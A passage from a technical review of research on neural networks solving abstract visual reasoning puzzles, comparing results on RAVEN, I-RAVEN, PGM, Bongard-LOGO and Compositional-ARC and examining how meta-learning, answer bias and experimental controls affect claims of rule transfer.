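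The table does not include a network trained in the ordinary way and then updated with the same gradient steps on the same solved puzzles. The results therefore show that the analogy loss helps a model trained with MAML, but not that MAML itself helps.

### From a single object to other layouts

Another experiment in the appendix changes the layout and the shapes together. The network trains on single-object puzzles with triangles, squares and hexagons, then solves puzzles in the other six layouts with pentagons and circles. The last column shows the scores that Zhuo and Kankanhalli measured for CoPINet after training on single-object puzzles, with the same shapes in training and testing.

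| Test layout | CoPINet, new shapes | With analogy loss, new shapes | CoPINet, familiar shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-by-two grid | 23.75 | 38.75 | 53.05 |
| Three-by-three grid | 18.75 | 36.25 | 49.81 |
| Side by side | 18.75 | 25.00 | 78.65 |
| One above the other | 26.25 | 26.25 | 87.20 |
| One inside another | 30.00 | 31.25 | 61.40 |
| Grid inside an object | 26.25 | 48.75 | 38.35 |

The analogy loss improved scores by 15 to 22.5 points in the three layouts with grids. In the other three layouts, the gains were five puzzles, one puzzle and none. Except in the layout with a grid inside an object, the improved model still did worse than plain CoPINet did with familiar shapes. New shapes may not fully explain this gap, because Kim and colleagues do not say how many puzzles they trained on for this test, and the two studies may have used different numbers.

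### How much the answer bias matters

All these experiments use RAVEN's original candidate answers, among which the correct one tends to have the most common attributes. When Hu and colleagues trained CoPINet on the candidates alone, it solved 94.2% of RAVEN's test puzzles, more than the 91.4% it solves with the matrix. On I-RAVEN, which removes the bias, the version trained without the matrix scored 14.2%, while the normal version scored 46.1% on average and 54.4% on single objects. CoPINet can therefore use the matrix to some extent, but much of its success on RAVEN probably comes from the candidates.

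This suggests another explanation for the result on pentagons and circles. A network that has learned to pick the candidate with the most common features only needs to detect that several candidates share a shape, whatever the shape is, and this strategy may transfer from triangles to pentagons more easily than a rule would. The score of 73.75% is far above the chance level of 12.5% but well below what a model that ignores the matrix achieves on ordinary RAVEN puzzles. Separating the two explanations would require testing a candidates-only network on the same pentagon puzzles, but Kim and colleagues report no such control.

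The training method may even encourage the shortcut. Noise in a matrix panel does not change the candidates, so a network that ignores the matrix gives the same answer for all eight damaged copies. For the copies whose answer no longer follows from the matrix, the shortcut is the only strategy that works. The analogy losses, however, do not use the candidates, so they cannot teach the shortcut directly. They shape how the image network processes panels, but the same network also processes the candidates, and better features would make those easier to compare too.

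The low-data results support the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues trained CoPINet on 658 RAVEN puzzles and got 44.5%, and it reached 60.0% with 651 puzzles and the smaller batch size. Hu and colleagues needed 42,000 puzzles from I-RAVEN to reach 46.1%. CoPINet did about as well with 650 biased puzzles as with 42,000 repaired ones, so it probably learned something about the bias.

The reviewers raised this problem before publication, and one asked for results on PGM and on a version of RAVEN with balanced candidates. The researchers ran additional experiments, but according to the reviews of the paper by Kim and colleagues, these did not use the full datasets, and on PGM the only model for comparison was WReN. One reviewer, who had praised the original results, wrote that the improvement had become marginal, "only slightly better than random guess". The training sets were small, so a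 low score does not prove that the method would fail with more data, but the large gains with little data have not been reproduced without the bias. The main results in the published paper come only from the original RAVEN.

The reviewers of the paper by Kim and colleagues split two to two on whether to accept it. Their main complaint was that the method was hard to understand, and the chair agreed that this was still a problem after the researchers replied.

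### Related results on I-RAVEN and PGM

Neither Zhuo and Kankanhalli nor the survey by Małkiński and Mańdziuk reports a replication of the method. Both list its RAVEN score of 93.7% but no PGM score, and the survey also lists no I-RAVEN score.

The nearest substitute is Małkiński and Mańdziuk's own method, Multi-Label Contrastive Learning. It also trains a network to represent puzzles with the same rules similarly and other puzzles differently, but it uses rule labels to select the pairs. Together with data augmentation, which adds flipped, rotated and rearranged versions of the puzzles, it raised CoPINet's accuracy on I-RAVEN from 46.1% to 57.1%. Comparing puzzles may therefore help without the answer bias, although part of the gain could come from the augmented puzzles. Even with both additions, CoPINet was less accurate than SRAN, the network that Hu and colleagues introduced with I-RAVEN,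 which reached 60.8% without them.

The survey also includes PGM results for the same method with the SCL network. The table compares training on answers alone, with rule-label prediction added, and with both rule-label prediction and the contrastive loss added.

| PGM regime | Answers only | With rule labels | With labels and contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 85.6 | 87.1 | 71.1 |
| Interpolation | 55.8 | 54.1 | 70.9 |
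| Extrapolation | 17.3 | 17.5 | 21.9 |
| Held-out pairs of attributes | 40.8 | 63.6 | 66.0 |
| Held-out pairs of triples | 64.5 | 64.0 | 71.7 |
| Held-out triples | 27.0 | 30.8 | 22.1 |
| Held-out line-type | 15.1 | 17.0 | 16.1 |
| Held-out shape-colour | 12.7 | 12.7 | 12.8 |

The contrastive loss lowered accuracy on ordinary puzzles by 16 points but raised it by almost 17 points in interpolation, where the values of colour or size are new. It also helped with new combinations of familiar triples. It worsened performance on unseen rule–attribute pairs and made no difference on unseen attributes.

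The way the method selects its pairs may explain this. Two puzzles count as similar if they share abstract structure, and in PGM that structure consists of triples that include the attribute. A puzzle with progression on size can therefore match another with progression on size, whatever the shapes look like, but progression on colour counts as a different structure. Training on such pairs teaches a network to ignore the particular values of an attribute, but gives it no reason to treat progression on size and progression on colour as the same rule.

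## Few-shot learners on held-out shapes and concepts

When Kim and colleagues added MAML to their method, the network probably trained on solved puzzles with pentagons and circles before it answered new ones. Two other studies also gave a meta-learner a few labelled examples of something held out, but their tasks were not matrix puzzles. Gupta and colleagues trained networks to judge whether two shapes are the same, holding out one kind of shape at a time, and the networks mostly succeeded on the held-out shapes. Nie and colleagues trained networks to find the concept that separates two sets of pictures, and those networks mostly failed on a concept held out from training.

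### Judging whether two shapes are the same

In the same-different task, a network must judge whether two shapes in an image are identical apart from their position. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The relation is similar to the constant rule in a matrix puzzle. Chimpanzees, ducklings and bees can judge sameness in some form, but convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across an image, have struggled with it. According to *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), convolutional networks trained from scratch tend to memorise their training examples instead of learning a relation that works for new shapes.

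One of Gupta and colleagues' ten tasks comes from the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, a set of 23 visual problems from 2011. The other nine come from *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?* (Puebla and Bowers, 2022), which redrew that problem with other shapes, such as filled polygons and arrows. The question is the same in all ten tasks, so a network that has learned sameness should be able to answer it in any of them.

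Gupta and colleagues tested small networks with two, four or six convolutional layers, followed by three layers of 1,024 units each. They generated 1,000 episodes for each task. Each episode had three query images and a support set of 4, 6, 8 or 10 images, split evenly between "same" and "different". If the four support sizes were equally common, an episode averaged ten images and the whole dataset had about 100,000. The ordinary networks trained on the same images.

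| | Ordinary training | Meta-training with MAML |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the images | One list, support and query images together | Episodes, each with one kind of shape |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.01 for the inner step, 0.0001 for the outer step |
| Two layers, familiar shapes | About 50%, apart from 99% on scrambled shapes and 80% on lines | About 50% on most tasks |
| Six layers, familiar shapes | About 50% | Almost 100% on all ten tasks |

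The meta-trained networks' accuracy rose sharply with depth, and the six-layer network gave consistent results across random seeds. Depth made no difference to the ordinary networks, whose average accuracy over ten seeds stayed at chance for all three designs.

The 99% on scrambled shapes probably has little to do with recognizing sameness. Gupta and colleagues suggest that shallow networks easily detect the straight, right-angled lines in these images. A simpler explanation may be how Puebla and Bowers made the images. They created the second shape in each "different" image by cutting a copy of the first into sections and moving them around, so a network can answer "different" whenever it detects fragments, without comparing the two shapes.

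Giving both kinds of network the same images is a better control than most studies in this field have, because it rules out the possibility that the meta-trained network had more or better data. But the networks differed in more than their training algorithm. The ordinary networks used a learning rate ten times that of MAML's outer step. They also had no labelled examples to adapt to when tested, whereas the meta-trained networks could adapt to each episode's support set.

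The comparison also does not measure transfer, because a network that scores 50% on familiar shapes has not learned the task and so has nothing to transfer to new shapes. The experiment with familiar shapes shows that MAML enabled a small network to learn a task that it could not learn with ordinary training. Larger networks can learn it with ordinary training, as Puebla and Bowers showed with ResNets, standard image networks with 18 to 152 layers, which they had first trained on photographs or sketches.

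### One kind of shape held out

To measure transfer, Gupta and colleagues meta-trained the six-layer network on nine of the ten tasks and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every task. Each test used new shapes but the same relation as the training tasks. In the terms used for matrix puzzles, this is a test of unseen values, like the pentagons and circles in Kim and colleagues' study.

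The table combines these results with the descriptions of the images by Puebla and Bowers.

| Held-out kind | Shapes | Second shape in a "different" image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Random outlines | Another random outline | About 95% or more |
| Irregular | Irregular polygons | A newly drawn polygon | About 95% or more |
| Regular | Regular polygons | A newly drawn polygon | About 95% or more |
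| Open | Irregular polygons with one side missing | A newly drawn polygon | About 95% or more |
| Wider line | Irregular polygons with thicker lines | A newly drawn polygon | About 95% or more |
| Random colour | Irregular polygons in a random line colour | A newly drawn polygon | About 95% or more |
| Filled | Irregular polygons filled with black | A newly drawn polygon | About 95% or more |
| Scrambled | Regular polygons | The same polygon in displaced pieces | Lower |
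| Lines | Two open squares joined at one side | The same squares joined at the opposite side | Lowest, but above 50% |
| Arrows | A line with one or two triangular heads | The same arrow with each head reversed | Lower |

Five of the seven kinds with high scores are irregular polygons or slight variations on them, so whenever the researchers held one of these out, the network still trained on four similar kinds. Going from thin lines to thick ones is a small change. But memorising individual shapes would not have helped, because the generator draws new polygons for every image. The network must have compared the two shapes in some way.

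The three kinds with lower scores are the only ones in which the two shapes in a "different" image consist of the same parts in another arrangement. In the other seven, the second shape is drawn independently and usually has different sides and angles. A network that checks only whether two shapes have the same parts would do well on those seven and badly on scrambled shapes, lines and arrows. This could explain the results, though nobody has tested it directly. It would mean the network learned something slightly different from sameness. But training always included at least two of the three difficult kinds, so the network had some reason to learn about arrangement too, and its score on lines was consistently above chance.

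### Labelled examples at test time

The comparison with earlier work depends on whether the network adapted to labelled examples of the held-out kind before answering. Gupta and colleagues describe this step for episodes in general and say that they used the same settings for the held-out test, but they do not explicitly say that the network adapted there. It probably did, because MAML optimises the starting weights for accuracy after adaptation, so there is no strong reason to expect those weights to reach 95% without it. However, the researchers describe using MAML more as a training algorithm than as a way of finding starting weights, which would fit a test without adaptation.

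If the network did adapt, it trained on 4 to 10 labelled images of, for example, arrows before it judged new arrows. The result would then show fast learning on unseen shapes, not transfer without examples. About 100,000 images failed to teach sameness to an ordinary network of the same design, so 4 to 10 could hardly have taught it from scratch. The network must have learned the relation in meta-training. But the examples could still have helped it adjust to a new drawing style or a new way of being different. Testing the same network with and without the inner step would show how much they contributed.

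In the equivalent experiment, Puebla and Bowers trained their ResNets in the ordinary way on nine kinds of images and tested them on the tenth without any labelled examples of it. Gupta and colleagues report that their much smaller network outperformed the ResNets by significant margins on scrambled shapes, lines and arrows. If their network adapted to labelled examples of the test images, part of its advantage may come from those examples.

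The two studies also measured success differently. Puebla and Bowers used the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen "same" image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "different" one. Suppose a network gives two "same" images the scores 0.9 and 0.8, and two "different" images 0.7 and 0.6. Its AUC is 1.0 because both "same" images score higher than both "different" ones. With a cut-off of 0.5, however, the network calls all four images "same" and its accuracy is 50%. Puebla and Bowers chose AUC because the best cut-off may vary from one kind of shape to another.

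This choice favours the ResNets because it does not penalise a badly placed cut-off, which a few labelled examples could otherwise help to correct. If both groups' scores follow normal curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.7 corresponds to an accuracy of at most 64%, and an AUC of 0.9 to at most 82%. An accuracy of 95% would require an AUC of about 0.99. On lines, all the models Puebla and Bowers tested had an AUC of 0.7 or less, which they call poor. Gupta and colleagues describe the ResNets as performing at chance there.

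Gupta and colleagues also say that their network needed much less data. This is true if the million or more photographs used to pretrain the ResNets count, but it is less clear for the same-different images alone. Gupta and colleagues' nine tasks, with 1,000 episodes each, contain about 90,000 images. Puebla and Bowers trained on 28,000 images when they used one kind of shape, and say that they kept the same settings for nine kinds, so the total for nine kinds was either 28,000 or 252,000.

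### How far variety alone goes

Puebla and Bowers provide evidence about the effect of varied training shapes without training in episodes. Besides ResNets, they tested a relation network, which compares all pairs of image regions much as WReN compares panels. When it trained only on the original random outlines, its AUC was at least 0.8 on irregular, regular, open, wider-line and scrambled shapes, between 0.7 and 0.8 on filled shapes, and 0.7 or less on random colours, lines and arrows. When it trained on all kinds of shapes except the one being tested, its AUC was at least 0.8 on everything but lines and arrows. Ordinary training on varied shapes therefore produces considerable transfer to new drawing styles.

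In another experiment, the networks also learned to say which of the two shapes was further to the right, and for that question they trained on images of every kind. They answered it almost perfectly for all the images, so they could process the pictures. Despite the added variety in training, the ResNets still did poorly at judging sameness for lines and arrows.

Puebla and Bowers then trained the networks on all ten kinds and tested them on four new ones. The networks achieved an acceptable AUC (0.7 to 0.8) only on rectangles, where the second shape has a different width or height. They did poorly on straight lines of different lengths, connected squares and connected circles. The connected squares are the familiar "lines" shapes with one horizontal line added. In the "different" images of both connected kinds, the second shape again has the same parts in another arrangement. The networks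 typically erred by classifying different shapes as the same.

These four kinds are a harder test than holding out one of ten kinds that mostly resemble each other, and Gupta and colleagues did not use them. Doing well on connected squares would be stronger evidence that a meta-trained network had learned an abstract relation than doing well on thicker lines.

### Bongard-LOGO

In the 1960s, the Russian computer scientist M. M. Bongard devised the original hundred Bongard problems to show how far machines were from human perception. Each problem has six pictures that share a concept and six that violate it. Nie and colleagues generated 12,000 such problems with a program that draws shapes in LOGO, a language in which a "turtle" leaves a trail as it follows commands. Each of these also has two test pictures, one that fits the concept and one that does not, so chance accuracy is 50%. In meta-learning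 terms, each problem is an episode with twelve support images and two queries.

The problems are of three types:

- In 3,600 free-form problems, the concept is a particular sequence of strokes, such as the outline of an ice-cream cone. Each problem has its own sequence.
- In 4,000 basic-shape problems, the concept is one or two shapes from a collection of 627, such as a fan together with a trapezoid.
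- In 4,400 abstract problems, the concept is one of 25 properties, such as "convex" or "symmetric", or a combination of them. Each abstract concept occurs in 20 problems, which makes 220 concepts.

Size, position and orientation never matter, but the style of a stroke matters in some problems. A trapezoid made of zigzags is still a trapezoid in a basic-shape problem, while in a free-form problem a zigzag and a straight line are different strokes. The network has to infer from the twelve pictures which features matter.

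There are four test sets. The free-form set uses drawings with one more stroke than the longest in training. The basic-shape set uses new combinations of two shapes. One abstract set contains 20 new combinations of two familiar properties, and the other contains the held-out concept, "have eight straight lines", alone or combined with another property. This last set has 320 problems, 20 for each of 16 concepts. Nie and colleagues expected the eight-line concept to be easy, since training includes other numbers of lines.

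In one example from Nie and colleagues, a shape has four straight lines in one problem and six in another, depending on whether a line that crosses another counts as one line or two. The network has to infer how to count the lines as well as the number.

### Six meta-learners and two other models

Nie and colleagues tested six meta-learning methods that together cover the three families. SNAIL processes the examples as a sequence. ProtoNet is the prototype method of Snell and colleagues. MetaOptNet fits a new linear classifier to the features of the support images for each problem, and ANIL is a version of MAML that adapts only the last layer. Meta-Baseline, like ProtoNet, compares queries with class prototypes. It was tested in two versions, one trained from scratch and one using an image network pretrained without labels.

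The two other models were a version of WReN and a plain convolutional network. All eight models used the same 15-layer image network. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Training | Longer free-form | New shape pairs | New property pairs | Held-out concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAIL | 59.2 | 56.3 | 60.2 | 60.1 | 61.3 |
| ProtoNet | 73.3 | 64.6 | 72.4 | 62.4 | 65.4 |
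| MetaOptNet | 75.9 | 60.3 | 71.7 | 61.7 | 63.3 |
| ANIL | 69.7 | 56.6 | 59.0 | 59.6 | 61.0 |
| Meta-Baseline | 75.4 | 66.3 | 73.3 | 63.5 | 63.9 |
| Meta-Baseline, pretrained | 81.2 | 65.9 | 72.2 | 63.9 | 64.7 |
| WReN | 78.7 | 50.1 | 50.9 | 53.8 | 54.3 |
| Convolutional network | 61.4 | 51.9 | 56.6 | 53.6 | 57.6 |
| Human experts | – | 92.1 | 99.3 | 90.7 | 90.7 |
| Human amateurs | – | 88.0 | 90.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 |

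The human scores come from 12 people, divided into "experts", who followed the instructions carefully, and "amateurs", who skimmed or ignored them. Each person solved 20 problems from each test set. The researchers treated the two abstract sets as one, so the table shows the same score for both. ProtoNet, the best model on the held-out concept, scored 25 points below the experts but less than six below the amateurs.

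All six meta-learners did better on the held-out concept than WReN and the plain network, but their scores of 61% to 65% are not far above chance. They may reach some of that margin without using the new concept. Most of the 16 test concepts combine eight straight lines with a familiar property such as symmetry, so a model might reject some pictures for lacking the familiar property.

The low scores are probably not mainly due to the new concept, because all eight models did slightly better on the held-out concept than on new pairs of familiar properties. SNAIL and ANIL did not reach 70% even on the training problems. Nie and colleagues do not report accuracy on familiar abstract concepts with new drawings, which is the baseline needed to measure how much the new concept lowered accuracy. PGM and A-I-RAVEN provide such a baseline through their validation sets. Without one, the result mainly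 shows that the models were weak at abstract Bongard problems in general.

### How much of the advantage is meta-learning

Nie and colleagues conclude that learning to learn is crucial for generalising to new concepts. WReN's accuracy of 78.7% in training and 54.3% on the held-out concept seems to support this. However, WReN also received all twelve support images with the test image and compared them in pairs, so it had the same information about each problem as the meta-learners but a different architecture. Nie and colleagues did not train one network with and without meta-learning on the same data, as was done in the same-different study.

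WReN's disadvantage also disappeared when the researchers replaced the benchmark with a simpler set of 12,000 problems, all free-form. WReN scored 74.5% on the free-form test, the highest of all eight models, while the pretrained Meta-Baseline scored 72.5% and ProtoNet 68.5%. The meta-learners' advantage therefore depends on the mixture of problem types and may reflect how well each architecture handles it.

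The researchers also tested whether the image network could recognise the properties. Given 14,000 positive and 14,000 negative examples of "convex", it recognised convex shapes in new pictures with 97.0% accuracy, and it did equally well on "have two parts". Poor perception is therefore not the problem for those two properties, but the researchers did not test line counting.

Nie and colleagues got better results from a variant of Meta-Baseline whose image network was first trained to reconstruct the drawing commands behind each picture. It reached 71.5% accuracy on the held-out concept, compared with 64.7% for the variant pretrained without labels. This gain of 6.8 points was larger than the gains on the other three test sets, which were between 2.3 and 3.5 points. This is probably because a drawing program lists every stroke, so a network that can recover the program has most of what it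 needs to count lines. The extra labels would then have given it a representation of line number that was not tied to the numbers used as concepts in training.

### Later scores

Later models have closed much of the gap to human experts. In *Supplementary Results for Funny-Valen-Tine*, Song and Yuan (2024) compare earlier methods with their model Valen, a transformer-based solver for matrix puzzles and Bongard problems. They also add two training methods to Valen, called "Tine" and "Funny". The table gives test accuracy in per cent, starting with the held-out concept.

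| Model | Held-out concept | New property pairs | New shape pairs | Longer free-form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBSD | 74.1 | 71.0 | 91.5 | 75.2 |
| PMoC | 76.0 | 77.3 | 97.7 | 90.6 |
| Triple-CFN | 78.1 | 78.0 | 98.2 | 92.0 |
| Valen | 76.5 | 77.5 | 97.8 | 91.0 |
| Valen with Tine | 77.8 | 78.0 | 98.2 | 92.4 |
| Valen with Funny | 79.8 | 80.3 | 98.8 | 93.4 |
| Valen with both | 82.9 | 84.6 | 99.6 | 95.2 |

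The full model scores 82.9% on the held-out concept, 17.5 points above ProtoNet and about eight below the human experts. On free-form and basic shapes, it matches or exceeds the experts. The abstract problems remain difficult, whether the property is new or only the combination is. Some of the older numbers in the comparison do not match their source. For example, Song and Yuan list MetaOptNet at 67.5% on the held-out concept, while Nie and colleagues measured 63.3%.

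On Bongard-LOGO, the "Funny" method randomly flips the training pictures or rotates them by multiples of 90 degrees. This is safe because orientation never matters in these problems. The method raised Valen's accuracy on the held-out concept by 3.3 points. Its designers used their knowledge of the benchmark to add variety in a property the network should ignore, much as Kim and colleagues did with new shapes.

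### One relation or many concepts

The training algorithm cannot explain why one study succeeded and the other mostly failed, because ANIL, a close relative of the MAML that Gupta and colleagues used, was among the weakest meta-learners on Bongard-LOGO. The two studies differ more in what the network has to learn.

In the same-different task, the correct answer depends only on the query. Two identical arrows are "same" whatever the support set contains. All 9,000 training episodes, which use nine kinds of shapes, therefore train the network to make the same judgement. Gupta and colleagues also describe their episodes as variations on one task, whereas meta-learning normally uses many different tasks.

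In a Bongard problem, the answer depends on the support set. A convex, symmetric shape may fit the concept in one problem and violate it in the next. The network needs to represent the relevant property and identify it from twelve pictures. There are also few problems per concept to learn from. Excluding the test sets, the training and validation data contain 184 abstract concepts with 20 problems each, and more than 6,500 free-form and basic-shape problems, each with a different concept.

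A meta-learner can learn many concepts in at least some settings. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) meta-trained four types of network on many concepts and tested them on new ones. The concepts were logical statements about four attributes, such as "red and large". Each attribute (colour, shape, size and pattern) had two values, so there were only 16 possible objects. After five labelled pictures, the meta-trained networks were right 82% to 86% of the time, while networks that started from random weights and took 200 training steps scored between 64% and 72%. With 15 labelled pictures, the meta-trained networks scored about 96%.

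These concepts were new only as combinations of familiar attributes, and the researchers drew them from the same source as the training concepts. The test is therefore comparable to the new property pairs in Bongard-LOGO, where the best of the six meta-learners scored 63.9% and the variant that first learned to reconstruct drawing commands scored 67.4%. The main difference is probably the pictures. With 16 objects, the network can easily learn to detect all four attributes, but Bongard-LOGO has hundreds of shapes in many styles, and a property such as "convex" can look different from one picture to the next.

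Bencomo and colleagues also ran a test similar to holding out eight lines when other numbers of lines are familiar. Their networks learned to predict the remainder after division by some number from noisy examples. Meta-training used odd divisors up to 40, and the test used the even ones in between. With 20 examples, the networks that read the numbers as images had roughly three to seven times as much error on even divisors as on odd ones. Their error on even divisors was still far smaller than that of networks that started from random weights and took ten training steps, so the meta-learned starting weights remained useful for new divisors.

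### Which result bears on rule transfer

The same-different study is closer to the hypothesis about rules because its network practises one relation on many kinds of material and then applies it to a new kind. A network might likewise practise progression on size, number and position before applying it to colour. The result suggests that meta-training can separate a relation from the shapes in which it appears, even in a plain network without relational attention or other designs that treat objects alike.

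The parallel is incomplete because the network compares the same attribute, the shapes of two outlines, in all ten tasks. Colour varies between the random-colour images but never decides the answer. A network that can judge whether two arrows have the same shape may not have learned to judge whether they have the same colour. A closer test would train the network to judge whether objects match in shape, size or position in different episodes, then test whether it can judge if they match in colour. That would still cover only the constant rule, since progression and arithmetic also need an order or a sum.

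Bongard-LOGO bears on whether a network can notice a property that never determined the answer in training. It does not test rule transfer, because the network must find the held-out concept itself rather than apply a learned rule to something new. Shape colour in PGM's held-out regime poses the same difficulty more severely, because no related shape-colour rule occurs in training, whereas Bongard-LOGO's training set includes concepts closely related to the held-out concept of eight straight lines.

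Song and Yuan's model, Valen, solves 98.5% of ordinary PGM puzzles. For the held-out regimes, they first trained it with rule labels, then kept the image network, reset the parts that extract and compare rules, and trained it again. This version scored 96.9% on held-out pairs of attributes and 96.2% on held-out pairs of triples, but 28.1% on held-out triples, 21.4% on line type and 12.8% on shape colour. Chance is 12.5%. On Bongard-LOGO, Valen scored 76.5% on the unseen concept even without the additional training methods, so a good score there does not imply that a model can apply a familiar rule to an unseen attribute.

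## Inferring and combining rules from examples in the input

A meta-learner can also take worked examples as part of its input and answer without updating its weights, as Lake and Baroni's transformer does after training on made-up languages. *Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to coloured grids, where the network has to infer several rules from examples and apply all of them to one object.

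### Learning without a change of weights

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, compare Lake and Baroni's method with MAML. The method puts the examples and the query in a single string and trains the network to output the correct answer to the query. Each training string corresponds to a whole MAML cycle. At test, the network receives another such string and answers directly.

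*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that a network can acquire this ability by training on a distribution of related tasks, and can then combine rules in new ways even where ordinary learning in the weights fails.

Frozen weights also limit which symbols the network can handle. It has one learned vector for each symbol in its vocabulary, so a new symbol in a test puzzle would have no vector, and there would be no gradient step to learn one. MAML can add new symbols at test time and train their vectors. For visual rules, this means that a rule can govern a property that no rule governed in training, but the network must already be able to encode that property.

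### Meta-learning for compositionality

Lake and Baroni call their method meta-learning for compositionality. Compositionality is the ability to understand a new combination from its known parts, as a child who knows "skip" and "backwards" understands "skip backwards". In this simplified episode, adapted from theirs, the last line is the query:

| Instruction | Output |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
| lug | blue |
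| dax fep | red red red |
| dax kiki lug | blue red |
| lug fep kiki dax | ? |

"Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, and "kiki" swaps what is on either side of it. The answer is red, blue, blue, blue. A real episode has 14 examples, some of which determine the order in which the operations apply.

Each episode has a grammar, made up of word meanings and operations, and the network never receives this grammar. Lake and Baroni generated 100,000 training episodes with varying grammars, so that memorised meanings would be useless, and kept the final test's grammar out of training.

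Training also includes copying, where a query repeats an instruction from the examples and the network has to find the match and reproduce its output. This rewards the network for using the examples. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) left copying out of the training, and accuracy on new queries fell from about 95% to 69%.

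Lake and Baroni's transformer has about 1.4 million weights. In the best of ten training runs, it answered every query of the test grammar correctly when it gave its most likely answer. The 25 people who took the same test gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time.

A transformer of the same design, trained in the ordinary way on the 14 examples without receiving them as input, scored 0% in all ten runs, even though the researchers used the test loss to choose when to stop training. Training it first on all the meta-training material, again without examples in the input, did not improve accuracy. This control is useful because it separates exposure to the material from practice in reading examples. Without the examples, though, the material is contradictory, since the same word means different things in different episodes.

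### Coloured grids with hidden rules

Compositional-ARC takes its format from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of grid puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each example is a pair of 10-by-10 grids, one before a change and one after. A grid contains one or two objects, and only one of them changes. There are five kinds of change, which Mondorf and colleagues call transformations:

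- translation: the object moves one cell right or down
- rotation: it turns 90 degrees either way
- reflection: it flips horizontally or vertically
- extension: it grows by one cell to the left or upwards
- colour change: it becomes red or orange

Three signals determine which transformations apply to an object: its shape, its colour, and the presence of a particular second object, the neighbour. Every yellow object might move down in one episode and flip in another. The network has to infer these pairings from twelve examples. Six show a single transformation, two for each signal. The other six show two transformations at once, two for each pair of signals. The query object carries all three signals, so the network must apply three transformations together.

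In one published episode, the shape signals a clockwise rotation, the colour a move to the right, and the neighbour an extension to the left. Suppose that the shape is an L and the colour is green. The examples then show the following:

| Object in the example | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| L in another colour, alone | Rotates |
| Green object of another shape, alone | Moves right |
| Any other object, beside the neighbour | Extends left |
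| Green L, alone | Rotates and moves right |
| L in another colour, beside the neighbour | Rotates and extends left |
| Green object of another shape, beside the neighbour | Moves right and extends left |

The query is a green L beside the neighbour. Applied one after another, the three transformations change it like this (the neighbour, which stays where it is, is left out):

```
Start     Rotate    Move      Extend
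...#..    .###..    ..###.    .####.
...#..    .#....    ..#...    .##...
...##.    ......    ......    ......
```

The order of rotating and extending matters, because an L that extended first would end up with seven cells instead of six. The examples with two transformations show the correct order, because they include an L that does both.

The network generates the whole output grid, and the main score counts an answer only if all 100 cells are correct. Unlike RAVEN, the task has no candidate answers that could leak the solution, and a network that applies only two of the three transformations generally scores zero. An accuracy of 50% would therefore be a much stronger result here than in a matrix puzzle with eight candidates.

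### Training the model

The model is a transformer with 5.7 million weights, similar in design to Lake and Baroni's. It cuts each grid into 25 patches of two by two cells, so an episode's examples and query come to 625 patches. Each cell can have one of ten colours, counting the black background, which gives 10,000 possible patches, each with its own learned vector. A patch with one red corner and the same patch with a green corner start out as unrelated symbols. The network has to learn from the episodes that they share a shape and that colour is a separate property, whereas Learn-VRF receives each attribute as a ready-made value.

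Five transformations make ten possible sets of three. Mondorf and colleagues trained on eight of these sets and reserved two for evaluation. The reserved sets were translation, rotation and extension, and translation, reflection and extension. In their first split of the data, this gave 82,908 episodes for training, 8,546 for validation and 8,546 for testing. They also trained the model to copy the example outputs.

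### Scores and ablations

The model solved 78.26% of the test queries on the first split. Mondorf and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other choices of held-out sets, and the average over all four splits was 86.73%. The table gives this average, along with results for an easier task and for versions with one component removed.

| Version | Accuracy | Standard deviation over the four splits |
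|---|---|---|
| Three examples of the full combination (easier task) | 98.78 | 1.99 |
| Single transformations and pairs as examples | 86.73 | 6.03 |
| Without copying practice | 69.05 | 9.23 |
| Without single transformations | 75.27 | 12.95 |
| Without pairs | 21.01 | 19.07 |

The model is almost perfect on the easier task, where the examples show the exact combination that the query needs. It can therefore perceive the signals and draw the results, and most of the remaining errors come from having to combine the parts itself.

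Removing the pairs hurts performance by far the most. Having fewer examples can't explain this, because the version without single transformations also has only six. The pairs contain more information. Someone who sees a green L rotate and move, and another L rotate and extend, can tell that the L shape signals rotation. To answer the query, the model also has to add only one transformation to a pair, but two to a single transformation, and single transformations don't show the order in which to apply them.

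Willkomm and colleagues think performance collapses without pairs because the model depends on combinations it was trained on. The result is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it, because the model lacked pairs both in training and in the examples given with each test query. Training a model with pairs and then leaving them out of the test examples would separate the two effects.

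The effect of the single transformations is less certain. By a rough calculation from the published spreads, the drop of 11.5 points is only about 1.6 standard errors of the difference, while the 17.7-point drop without copying is about 3.2. The drop without copying also agrees with what Willkomm and colleagues found for language.

Mondorf and colleagues also built a richer dataset, with moves of one or two cells in four directions, extensions in four directions and four target colours. By their list, this doubles the number of specific transformations from 10 to 20. The model scored 88.10%, about ten points higher than on the first split of the original dataset, which used the same random seed. More variety in training may have helped, but the comparison rests on a single run of each, and the original score also varied by several points between splits.

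Mondorf and colleagues chose the training settings by validation accuracy, and the validation episodes contain the same held-out combinations as the test episodes, which makes the results harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues' pentagon experiment had a similar weakness. It probably had little effect on Mondorf and colleagues' results. If they chose the settings on the first split, as seems likely, that split should have benefited most, yet the overall figure implies that the other three averaged about 89.6%.

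The second problem is that all validation and test episodes use held-out combinations, so there is no baseline score for new episodes with familiar combinations. Unlike in PGM, we therefore can't tell how much of the 13% error rate is due to the new combinations.

The comparison with ordinary training is weak as well. Mondorf and colleagues trained a transformer on single grid pairs that all followed one fixed grammar. It fitted more than 99% of the training pairs and solved none of the unseen combinations. But it had 1,260 training pairs, while the meta-trained model had ten queries in each of 82,908 episodes. The test set also contained only 20 pairs. Gupta and colleagues ran a much better control by giving both kinds of network the same images.

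### Test-time training

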